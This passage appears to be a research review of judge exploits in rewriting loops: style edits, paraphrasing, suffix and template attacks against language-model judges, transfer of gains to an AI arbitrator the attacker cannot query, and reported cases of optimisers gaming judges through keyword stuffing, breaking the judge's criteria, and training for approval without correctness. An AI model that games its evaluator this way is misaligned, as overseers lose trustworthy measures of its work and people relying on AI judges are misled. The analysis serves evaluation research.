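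Better answers do not seem to explain the higher marks. In mathematics and reasoning, where the preambles raised the scores most, 44.2 per cent of final answers were correct with preambles and 45.9 per cent without. The answers with preambles did have a clearer layout, with headed paragraphs. Expert annotators also rated Command R7B's answers from 1 to 10 across all subjects, without knowing which came from the attack. Their average was 6.24 with preambles and 6.22 without, while the judge's average rose by 0.64. Most of the gain with this judge was therefore probably a judge exploit.

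## How can a better text be told from an exploited judge?

Alazraki and colleagues could attribute most of their gain to a judge exploit because they had an answer key and blind marks from human annotators, neither of which came from the judge. Many studies of rewriting loops lack both. Researchers can choose from five tests, each of which answers only part of the question.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
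|---|---|---|
| Blind human ratings of both versions | Whether competent readers also prefer the new text | Whether the text is better or merely more persuasive |
| Fresh scores from the same judge | How much of the gain was luck | Whether the rest is improvement or exploit |
| Scores from a held-out judge of another model family | Whether the gain depends on one judge's quirks | Biases that both judges have |
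| A check against correct answers | Whether the text has become more accurate | Clarity, and any text that has no answer key |
| Subtraction of measured quality | Whether the score rose more than a separate measure did | Anything the separate measure misses |

Human ratings are the best available test, since a judge exploit is by definition a change that would not raise a competent human's score. They work best when the human and the judge both mark on a scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), on the errors judges introduce into self-improving systems, points out that pass-or-fail marks hide a judge's leniency. In one of its code reviews, the judge gave 4 out of 5 and the human gave 2. Human marks can be wrong too, especially for long or complex texts.

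### Why a gain with the same meaning may be deserved

Kaneko and Yang and colleagues both rely on preserved meaning, since a higher score looks undeserved if the new text makes the same claims as the old one. That follows only if the judge is supposed to ignore how well a text is written. Suppose the tenant's statement says, "As regards the stain of which the landlord complains, I refer to the inventory, signed by us both on 2 March, in which it appears." The attacker model changes this to "The inventory we both signed on 2 March lists the stain the landlord complains about." The claims are the same, but a busy adjudicator could easily miss the point of the first version. A judge that marks clarity should score the second version higher, while one that marks only the strength of the evidence should score them equally, unless it misunderstood the first version, in which case the higher score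 corrects a mistake.

A filter that rejects changes in meaning can also reject the best edits. In the deposit example, the edit that improved the statement added an inventory and a photograph, which changed what the statement claimed. A strict filter would have blocked that edit but allowed the headings and italics.

### Checking against correct answers

An answer key avoids this problem when a claim is true or false regardless of its wording. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) used benchmark results as the answer key for hypotheses about machine learning. It compared hypotheses from a system optimised for a judge's scores with hypotheses that the same models wrote directly. With each of the three models and under each of the eleven definitions of truth tested, the optimised system's share of true hypotheses was less than 0.8 times the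 share from direct generation.

Part of the difference may arise because the optimised system made different types of claim. But on one benchmark, its claims also held less often within the one type that both approaches often used. With Claude Sonnet, 49 per cent of the optimised system's claims of this type held, compared with 65 per cent for direct generation. The figures were 52 and 89 per cent with Claude Opus, and 62 and 66 per cent with GPT. These results come from a single run of the optimiser, and the researchers do not claim that optimising for a judge always has this effect.

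A judge can also err when it compares a text with a recorded answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that correctly identified a revenue target as an invalid clause in a services agreement. The system explained that the contractor could not control revenue, while the recorded answer said that the clause belonged in another type of contract. The judge marked the correct answer wrong because the explanations did not match.

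### Subtracting measured quality

Li and colleagues' correction for real improvement is part of RobustJudge, their framework for testing judges. A separate program measures the quality of each text before and after the attack. If the score goes from *s* to *s′* on a ten-point scale and measured quality goes from *q* to *q′* on a scale from 0 to 1, then

*corrected gain = 0.1 × (s′ − s) − (q′ − q)*

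The factor 0.1 puts both changes on the same scale. The average over all the texts is the "improved score difference rate", or iSDR.

Suppose a judge's score rises from 4 to 8 while measured quality rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The corrected gain is

*0.1 × (8 − 4) − (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28*

The quality measure therefore leaves 0.28, or 2.8 of the 4 points, unexplained. An exploit could explain the rest, but so could luck, persuasion or an improvement the program didn't detect.

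The result also depends on how measured quality is converted into the judge's points. The formula assumes that 0.1 of measured quality is worth one point. Suppose that, among texts nobody has tampered with, a difference of 0.12 in measured quality usually goes with a difference of three points in a fair score. Real improvement would then explain three of the four points, and the unexplained remainder would be 0.10 instead of 0.28.

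For translations and summaries, RobustJudge measures quality with BLEURT, a program trained on human ratings to compare a text with a reference answer. For code it uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow. Both give higher scores to texts that resemble one particular answer, so a good translation can lose marks for choosing different words from the reference. The method is hard to apply to the tenant's statement, which has no reference to compare it with.

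The published results give reason for caution about these measures. One attack appends a long, irrelevant suffix to a translation. Subtracting the corrected gain from the uncorrected one shows that this attack raised measured quality by 0.33, though no reader would find the padded translation better. Either BLEURT misjudged the padded text or the table contains an error. In both cases, the correction hides any effect the suffix had on the judge.

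For logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, Li and colleagues found resemblance to a reference unsuitable as a measure of quality, so they set quality to zero both before and after the attack. The formula therefore subtracts nothing, and if a loop turned a wrong answer into a right one, the entire rise in the score would count as manipulation. For these tasks, an answer key could have shown whether the text had improved. The tables are also inconsistent with the rule. In mathematics, the corrected and uncorrected gains should be identical, but they differ for two of the four judges.

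### What counts as a successful attack

In pointwise judging, RobustJudge counts an attack as a success whenever the corrected gain is above zero, so an attack can succeed even when the judge's score falls, provided measured quality falls further. For example, when Li and colleagues added a universal phrase to translations judged by Qwen2.5-7B, the average score fell by 0.94 points out of 10, yet the attack success rate was 80 per cent.

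The success rate also doesn't show how large the gains are. In a comparison of judges under seven attacks, JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, had the lowest rate at 69 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 71 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 had 75 per cent. But the average corrected gain was 0.12 with GPT-4o and 0.56 with DeepSeek-R1.

Success rates need a different correction when a judge decides which attacks worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied attempts to get models to produce harmful output. It multiplied each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of the judge's reported successes that were genuine. In one case, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction.

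### Loops against fixed templates

RobustJudge covers 15 attacks and eight tasks, with 20 to 30 examples per task. Eight of the attacks are fixed, and most of these add a ready-made passage intended to influence the judge. The strongest fixed attack combines several such passages. The other seven, including AdvEval, PAIR and TAP, search for a text that will influence the judge.

The table shows results for 30 translations by Qwen2.5-7B. The first number in each cell is the average rise in the judge's score, on a 0-to-1 scale, and the second is the corrected gain. All four judges are small open models that newer ones have long replaced.

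| Judge | Combined template | AdvEval | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.32 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.59 |

The corrected gain is larger than the uncorrected one in every cell, so quality as measured by BLEURT fell. It fell by 0.02 to 0.06 with AdvEval, 0.14 to 0.19 with PAIR and 0.18 to 0.21 with TAP. BLEURT has faults, but a large rise in the judge's score together with a clear fall in measured quality is good evidence of a judge exploit.

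Before the correction, all three loop methods beat the combined template with three of the judges and lost to it with Llama. For translations by OpenChat-3.5, however, none of the search-based attacks had a higher success rate than the combined template with any of five judges. The corrected gains for those translations are unreliable. The template adds the same passage to the same translations whichever judge scores them, so the change in measured quality should not depend on the judge, but the changes implied by the published figures range from almost nothing to a rise of 0.26.

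For the OpenChat translations, Li and colleagues also ran pairwise comparisons between the altered text and the reference. An attack's success rate here is the share of these comparisons in which the judge did not choose the reference.

| Judge | Combined template | AdvEval | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28% | 28% | 22% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 60% | 33% | 50% |
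| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 20% | 52% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that attacks do worse in pairwise judging because the judge has a sound text to compare with the altered one. The largest judge, Llama 3.3 70B, almost always chose the reference. The table has no baseline for how often each judge would have preferred the original translation to the reference. Each comparison also runs in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first text would give every attack a 50 per cent success rate.

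These results are weak evidence about a loop that has to produce a credible document. The sample text from PAIR is a general passage addressed to a language model, not a translation, and the one from TAP seems to consist of the attack's own working instructions. AdvEval's sample reads like a translation, but it dates a scientific announcement to Tuesday, while the other attacks' versions date it to Monday. Only a person who compared the sample with the source would notice the error.

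The tables compare tasks only for fixed templates. Averaged over four judges, the combined template succeeded in 98 per cent of cases for translation, 89 per cent for summaries and 65 per cent for knowledge questions. Li and colleagues conclude that judges are easier to manipulate on tasks where surface features such as fluency matter. But the template also succeeded in 89 and 83 per cent of cases on the two reasoning tasks, so most of the difference comes from the knowledge questions. The success rates also mean different things across tasks, because the correction for quality is supposed to be zero on reasoning and knowledge tasks.

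### The test on Alibaba's judge

PAI-Judge resisted nearly every attack. In the published examples, each of seven fixed attacks, including the combined template, left the overall mark at 2 out of 10. PAIR alone also had little effect. But when Li and colleagues added a long, irrelevant suffix to PAIR's text, the overall mark was 8 and the marks for individual criteria averaged 9.5.

They report that the text deserved a mark close to zero, so this result points to an exploit even without a quality measure. The attack tended to work better with longer suffixes. It worked on a larger version of the service, PAI-Judge-Plus, only when the suffix approached 2,000 letters.

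### Re-scoring by other model families

An advantage can also remain when the judge changes. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) searches for instructions that make a model answer questions well. The method keeps a pool of instructions and has a judge compare the answers that two of them produce. It chooses comparisons that are likely to be informative, records the wins, and from time to time replaces the weakest instructions with variants of the leading ones. The rival method, SPO, compares one new instruction with the current best and keeps the winner.

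Llama 3.3 70B wrote the instructions, chose between the answers and gave the final marks. The Duel Optimizer's lead could therefore have come from fitting Llama's preferences more closely. To test this, Wu and colleagues picked ten instructions from each method at random and had four other judges mark the answers those instructions had already produced, using a scale of 1 to 5 and human-written reference answers.

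| Judge | Duel Optimizer | SPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The lead held with every judge, although it was half as large with the newest one. This is good evidence that a quirk of Llama's doesn't fully explain the lead, and a small blind test with human raters gave the same result. But SPO also used Llama's preferences to choose its instructions, so if both methods had exploited Llama to the same extent, the lead would look the same. A comparison with an instruction that nobody had optimised would have shown how much of the total gain carried over to the other judges.

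Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests provide a check of that kind. The answers are marked against a key, so flattery cannot raise the scores. On 14 of 16 tasks, accuracy was higher than without any special instruction, and on one puzzle about who is lying it rose from 77 to 94 per cent. On a geometry task, accuracy rose from 43 to 60 per cent, but the same pool contained an instruction that reached 71 per cent. Llama missed it because it chose the correct answer only 59 per cent of the time when two answers differed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 87 per cent of the time.

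### Why agreement among judges is not proof

Judges from different companies can make the same mistake. All five judges in Yang and colleagues' study gave higher scores to longer texts and to italics, so padding that raised a text's score with one judge would probably raise it with the other four. Human feedback is one source of shared errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies.

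A simple model shows what a held-out judge can separate. Write the change in judge *j*'s score as

*Δsⱼ = Δq + b + dⱼ + e*

where *Δq* is real improvement, *b* is the effect of anything else that sways all the judges, *dⱼ* is the effect of judge *j*'s own quirks and *e* is luck. Suppose the tenant's score rises by 3 points during the loop and the rise shrinks to 2.5 when the same judge scores both versions afresh. Several held-out judges then give an average rise of 1.6. About 0.5 points were luck and 0.9 came from the first judge's quirks. The remaining 1.6 is *Δq + b*. More judges would make that figure more precise, but they could not show how much of it was real improvement.

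Two judges can also prefer the same text for different reasons. When a second judge scored the machine-learning hypotheses, it rated the optimised sets higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six comparisons. Its total score hardly changed, so the total alone would have hidden these differences.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for rewriting web pages so that AI search engines cite them, recommends using different model families to write and to judge. It also recommends hiding from the judge which version is which, shuffling the order of the versions, and having people mark a sample. Finally, it recommends keeping one measure that needs no judge, such as whether anyone clicks the link. In the deposit dispute, that could mean asking for the signed inventory and checking whether it lists the stain.

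## Do human readers agree when the judge's score rises?

In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, human annotators scored the drafts from every round of rewriting, using the same criteria as the judge. The two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023, so the results are old, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge marked each draft from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall mark, and wrote comments. The attacker, which was the same language model as the judge, received both the marks and the comments when it revised the essay. Pan and colleagues ran each essay through the five-round loop four times, varying how much of the earlier exchange the two roles received, which produced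 92 sequences of drafts for each model.

Three annotators marked each draft. They were native English speakers who taught a humanities subject or had a degree in one. No annotator saw two drafts from the same sequence, so nobody could give a draft credit for improving on the previous one.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar marks. During rewriting, the judge's marks rose well above the annotators' and then levelled off, while the annotators' average fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of marks kept rising, which suggests that the rewriting made some real improvements. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the gap was smaller, and the annotators' marks rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to show that stronger models are less prone to inflating marks.

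One of the published examples is an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. After the third set of comments, which contained only praise, the attacker model returned the essay unchanged. The judge then lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. In the next version, the attacker model cut the student's closing joke about reaching the top three and added two sentences about a "leadership philosophy". The judge raised its mark for style from 8 to 9, though many human readers would probably have preferred the joke.

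### What the judge had already seen

As a control, Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge, with the same instructions, score each draft on its own without seeing the conversation. Its scores did not influence the rewriting. With GPT-3.5, they stayed close to the human annotators' scores. Both copies were the same model reading the same text, and an exploit in the essay itself would have raised the second copy's scores too, so the gap between the two copies' scores must come mainly from the conversation.

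If the tenant revises the deposit statement in one long chat and the score rises from 5 to 9, the same model might give the final version only a 6 in a new chat.

The size of the gap also depended on how many earlier rounds each role could see:

| Attacker model sees | Judge sees | Gap between judge and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 earlier round | 1 earlier round | Clear |
| 3 earlier rounds | 3 earlier rounds | Larger |
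| 1 earlier round | 3 earlier rounds | Not statistically significant |
| 3 earlier rounds | 1 earlier round | Not statistically significant |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles misread the criteria in the same way because they are the same model and share the same context. The shared model can't be the whole explanation, since the second copy of the judge was also the same model and did not overrate the drafts. The judge may instead have rewarded drafts for following its own advice, but that should have happened in the mixed settings too, where the judge could still see an earlier round.

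The mixed settings may also differ less than the table suggests. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a real gap can easily miss statistical significance. A significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another do not prove that the settings differ.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* cites the experiment as a case of a loop that hacks its own evaluator. For GPT-3.5, the control supports the narrower conclusion that the judge became unreliable as the conversation went on, while the text itself did little to mislead a reader who hadn't seen the conversation. In BITE and in Kaneko's paraphrasing attack, the judge assesses each version without a shared conversation, so this kind of inflation shouldn't explain their gains.

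### Patent drafts and a newer judge

The closest comparison with a 2026 model comes from patent drafting. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol turn scientific reports into patent applications. A separate judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria and wrote a report with suggestions. In one condition, the drafting model received the judge's report before each revision, and in the other it was only told to improve the draft. The judge scored every draft five times, and the scores below are averages over nine inventions after four rounds.

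| Drafting mode | Start | Revision without the report | Revision with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

As with the chatbot answers, much of the gain did not depend on the judge's feedback. In Instant mode, revision without the report gained 0.90 points, 70 per cent of the 1.28 gained with it. With more reasoning, the share was about half.

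A patent attorney then marked 22 drafts on the same criteria. The correlation in the next table is 1 if the attorney's and the judge's marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Criterion | Correlation | Judge's average mark minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Strength of the technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
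| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience during examination | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge whose scores are all too high by the same amount still puts texts in the right order, so the judge's generosity is not in itself a problem for a loop. The low correlations are more worrying. On the claims, which define what a patent protects, the judge's marks barely predict which drafts the attorney would prefer. This may be partly because the drafts were similar in quality, since a correlation is hard to detect when the marks lie close together.

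The overall correlation of 0.72 is fairly high, but it is a correlation across different drafts, so it does not show that the attorney's mark would rise as a single draft went through the loop. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that a higher score from the judge does not prove that a patent application is better. They also used only one attorney, and another might have marked the drafts differently.

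### Convincing but wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a clearer gap between score and quality. This study trained a model on a judge's approval instead of rewriting individual texts, and it checked answers against an answer key instead of using human readers. The model, Gemma 3 12B, solved school mathematics problems and judged its own solutions.

Before training, the judge approved about 65 per cent of the solutions, but only 24 per cent were correct. After one round of training, approval rose to between 81 and 86 per cent in three of five runs, while the share of correct answers stayed between 23 and 25 per cent. In the other two runs, approval fell slightly.

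The inflation in this experiment came from the text, unlike the inflation in the essay experiment. A second judge, Qwen3-4B, re-marked the solutions from three of the runs. In the two runs where approval had risen, the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 34.5 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Qwen3-4B had taken no part in the training conversation, so the solutions themselves must have become more convincing. It is unknown whether they would also have convinced a person.

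### An optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports on systems that reviewed contracts for a business. One language model reviewed the clauses, and a second, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to raise its scores. One score came from a judge that compared the first model's explanations with those of human contract reviewers.

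The judge accepted explanations more often when they contained certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the instructions to make every explanation open with a fixed passage full of them. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in finding defective clauses did not change.

This is good evidence of a judge exploit, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the test sets for this kind of review contained fewer than 20 cases. In a set that small, 23.1 per cent can only be 3 cases out of 13, and 80.0 per cent could be 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two rates were probably not measured on the same cases. People did not rate the new explanations, and some of these may have become easier to follow. Wahi, who wrote both papers, describes the case as evidence of exploitation, not as a controlled measurement of how score and quality change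 over a whole search.

The first of the two papers also describes an attempt to bring a judge's scores closer to those of experts. The judge scored the code in 54 software directories on a scale of 1 to 5. After each round, the optimiser changed the judge's instructions in response to the judge's errors.

| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
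| 1 | None (baseline) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the marks | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limits on marks for one class of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits for a second class of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the mark, not after it | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better-worded criteria brought no improvement. The sixth round, which changed only the order of the output, produced three more exact matches than the baseline. The average error also fell, which suggests that the gain was more than luck, but each figure comes from a single run.

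Most of these comparisons are also with a language model's marks rather than experts' marks. Senior engineers marked only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model, adjusted until its marks were close to theirs, marked the other 39. The judge matched the reference mark exactly on 12 (80 per cent) of a subset of 15 directories, apparently the ones the engineers had marked, but on only 16 of the other 39. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* attributes the difference to overfitting, but it could also mean that the judge agreed better with the engineers than with the other model.

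In an early version of the system, agreement with the reference marks rose because the judge had stopped working. The optimiser replaced the judge's criteria with a placeholder, and the judge responded with text that contained no marks. The program then recorded every mark as 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the reference marks than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been. The system therefore adopted the broken instructions.

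### How often a judge's "success" is a real one

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with people on a much larger scale. It studied red-teaming, where an attack counts as a success if a judge decides that the target model's response is harmful. The researchers used five methods to put harmful requests to four open models. People then labelled only the responses that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that the model had at least partly complied.

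The published totals conflict. The abstract gives 6,642 labels and a later passage 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to the larger number. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78 per cent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 per cent. These percentages are the wrong way round. The judge's precision was therefore

*1,437 / 6,642 = 0.216*

Suppose that this judge reports a success rate of 60 per cent for some attack. Multiplying by the precision gives a corrected rate of

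*0.60 × 0.216 = 0.13*

so only about 13 per cent of the attempts really succeeded. This is a simplified example, because precision differs between attacks and the pooled figure depends on how many responses each attack contributed. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. If 5 per cent of the unflagged responses were harmful, they would add 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, for a true rate of 15 per cent. The audit can't supply that number, since nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

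The Best-of-N attack dropped from the highest reported success rate to the lowest after the correction. It makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study, until the judge labels a response harmful. With so many attempts, it will eventually get a harmless response that the judge mislabels. A rewriting loop that sends a judge hundreds of versions can find the judge's mistakes in the same way.

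The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The results varied with the attack and with the model that had written the response:

- On responses to plain requests without any attack, a judge from the HarmBench benchmark was right in 45 per cent of cases when Llama 3.1 8B had written them and 58 per cent when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had.
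- The JailJudge model had to give harmful responses from Llama higher scores than harmless ones. It ranked a random pair correctly 64 per cent of the time for an attack called GCG, but only 48 per cent for a version of GCG that learns from a judge's feedback.

The average accuracy was 57 per cent according to the text and 53 per cent according to a chart caption. Both figures are close to chance, but the test was unusually hard because it left out every response that StrongREJECT had recognised as harmless, including the obvious refusals. The result therefore shows that judges are bad at catching another judge's false alarms. They would probably be more accurate on an ordinary mix of responses.

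The audit also divides attacks into those that exploit a judge and those that do not, and puts PAIR in the second group as independent of judge feedback. But it also describes PAIR's attacker model as using feedback from a safety judge to refine its attempts, which makes PAIR a poor baseline for measuring how much that feedback contributes. Human labellers did not rate the responses as consistently more harmful over the course of the attacks. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so this part of the audit offers little evidence of a growing gap between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

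### Revisions that people preferred

The best evidence that human readers agree with the judge comes from *APRES*, in which blind readers mostly preferred the revised machine-learning papers. The system first searched for scoring criteria that predict how often a paper will be cited. A language model then revised the text for up to 120 steps, repeatedly continuing from the highest-scoring version. The program blocked changes to results tables.

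Three readers, all with a relevant doctorate or working towards one, compared the two versions of each paper and chose the higher-quality one. All three preferred the revision for 174 papers, two of them for 113, one for 65 and none for 12. A majority preferred the revision for 79 per cent of the papers, and it received 813 of the 1,092 votes, or 74 per cent. The published confidence interval, 70.1 to 79.0 per cent, appears to be for the share of votes, although the paper presents it alongside the majorities.

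Human readers thus agreed with the direction of the change, but their choices don't show whether the gain in the score was the right size. The model o3 raised the judge's average mark for borderline papers by 3.33 points, but a reader who slightly preferred the new version counted the same as one who found it far better. The readers also did not compare these revisions with a plain rewrite. When the researchers removed the special criteria or the search, the judge's gain for borderline papers fell to 1.24 or 1.46 points, but people might have liked those versions just as much. *APRES* also cannot guarantee that the revisions left the science intact, so readers may have preferred some revisions because they overstated the papers' claims.

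In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) studied fiction, non-fiction and marketing texts. They trained a scoring model on paragraphs that language models wrote and professionals then edited. An editing model produced several revisions of a text, and the scoring model picked the best, without further rounds. Nine experienced writers agreed with the scoring model's preferences 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when its scores were more than one point apart.

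General-purpose language models would have been much less useful as judges. In 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, the scoring model chose the better text 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, all now superseded, did little better than chance, and they did especially badly when one text was by a person and the other by a machine. In one example, a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature.

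*LLM Review* (2026) reports better results for an ordinary judge. A small Llama model revised creative writing after feedback from other language models, and both people and a judge marked the results on five criteria from 0 to 5. The human and judge averages differed by at most 0.018 points. However, the human averages all lay between 3.94 and 4.02, so a judge that gave every text about 4 would also have come close. The researchers also report that the judge tracked the human ranking. Close agreement on finished texts does not by itself show that people would have marked the earlier drafts lower.

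People may prefer shorter texts than language-model judges do. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), users rated documents that Gemini, Claude and GPT models had revised repeatedly. They gave lower ratings to revisions that added more text and higher ratings to those that cut more. The amount of added text had no significant effect on whether the edits were correct. BITE's five judges favoured longer texts. A loop that pads a document to raise such a judge's score could therefore make the document less attractive to people, though the texts and tasks differed.

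### Scores that predict persuasion

A score can also guide a model towards replies that change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how much each reply would shift a person's beliefs. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can make a chatbot substantially more persuasive. Here too, the scoring model had learned from human reactions, and the aim was to change beliefs, whether or not the arguments were sound.

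An untrained judge is a poor guide to what people find persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models and people on which arguments had changed someone's mind. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both responded to the strongest signs of a persuasive argument. Beyond those, people responded more to new content and assertive language, and the models more to formatting and closeness to the topic. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A sentence about the hardship of losing £900 might therefore help the tenant more with a human adjudicator than with a language-model judge, while headings might help more with the language-model judge.

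## Would the gain reach a judge the attacker cannot query, such as an AI arbitrator?

An author who gets only one decision from the real judge can first run the rewriting loop against a *substitute judge*, such as a commercial chatbot with a marking prompt, and then send the real judge the highest-scoring text. The tenant could do this with any chatbot before submitting the statement about the deposit.

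What matters then is transfer. If the substitute's average score rises from *s₀* to *s₁*, and the real judge would give the same two versions *r₀* and *r₁*, the share of the gain that transfers is

*(r₁ − r₀) / (s₁ − s₀)*

Suppose the substitute's score for the tenant's statement rises from 5 to 8, while the real judge would give the first version 6 and the last one 7. The share of the gain that carries over is one third. The tenant can't learn this share, or whether an edit lowered the real judge's score, because the real judge scores only one version. In Yang and colleagues' study, for example, special characters were associated with higher scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash but lower scores from o3-mini.

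### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Kaneko used the paraphrasing attack to optimise abstracts against one AI reviewer, then had other AI reviewers score the papers. The scores in the table are averages over the five conferences, so they mix several scales. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Original | Judge under attack | Other judges | Share that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
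| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

Kaneko does not say whether the rows are attacker models or judges. They are probably attacker models, because the scores in the third column match, within rounding, the averages of one of the two sets of results Kaneko reports for those attackers. If so, the third column, like the main results, may include some luck from the search. The other judges gave no feedback during the search, so their scores contain no such luck. With that luck removed from the third column, the shares would be higher. If 0.3 points of the 1.5 gained with GPT-4o were luck, the share would be 0.8 / 1.2 = 67 per cent.

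A second problem has the opposite effect. Plain paraphrases, written without any feedback, averaged 3.04 over the five conferences, already 0.34 above the originals. An author deciding whether practice is worth the trouble would therefore need to compare it with a plain paraphrase. Measured from 3.04, the shares fall to 40 per cent for GPT-4o, 13 per cent for Gemini and 52 per cent for Claude.

Kaneko concludes that the attack exploits weaknesses that different models share. The results show that a quirk of one judge can't explain the whole gain, but shared weaknesses are not the only other possible explanation, since a clearer abstract would also raise several judges' scores. Kaneko also argues that an author can succeed without knowing which model the reviewer is, because OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, two open models that never served as reviewers, still raised scores. But both models received the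 reviewer's scores in every round. The results therefore show that the attacker and the judge can be different models, but not whether the attack works when the judge gives no feedback.

Kaneko found that language-model reviewers tended to give higher scores to paraphrases written by the same model. The difference was large for GPT-4o and Claude and slight for Gemini. An author who can find out which model the real judge uses could therefore use that model both to rewrite the text and as the substitute judge.

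Yang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about BITE, their attack that uses eight kinds of style edit. They took answers that had succeeded against one judge, had each of the other four judges score them, and measured the share that also succeeded against each one. They describe these rates as low and conclude that attacks exploit each model's particular preferences.

Attacks that worked on Qwen3-235B carried over relatively well to other judges, but attacks developed on other judges seldom worked on Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Yang and colleagues suspect that developers train other models on Qwen's output and that those models pick up its preferences, but they did not test this.

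### Why the results can differ

One of the two studies measures how much of the average gain transfers and the other measures how often the attack succeeds, so a low success rate is compatible with a sizeable average gain. Suppose ten answers each gain 2 points with the substitute judge. If three of them gain 4 points with a second judge and the other seven gain nothing, the average gain is 1.2 points, so 60 per cent of the gain transfers, but the success rate is only 30 per cent. If all ten gain 1 point with a third judge, only 50 per cent of the gain transfers, but the success rate is 100 per cent if any rise counts as a success.

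The edits also differ, and judges may well disagree more about BITE's emojis and invented books than about the wording of Kaneko's abstracts. But all five of Yang and colleagues' judges preferred longer texts and italics, and the researchers do not explain why this did not lead to more transfer.

Luck may account for part of the difference. BITE uses one score per version in pointwise judging, while Kaneko's loop averages eight. BITE therefore counts as successes more versions that scored well by chance, and that luck would not carry over to a second judge. Kaneko's larger budget could also have reduced transfer, since 2,048 queries allow a much closer fit to one judge's quirks than 26 do.

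The possible gain also depends on the starting text. Kaneko's papers had low scores and plenty of room to rise, while Yang and colleagues began with strong answers from GPT-4.1-mini. If a second judge had given one of those answers 8 out of 9, the score could rise by at most one point.

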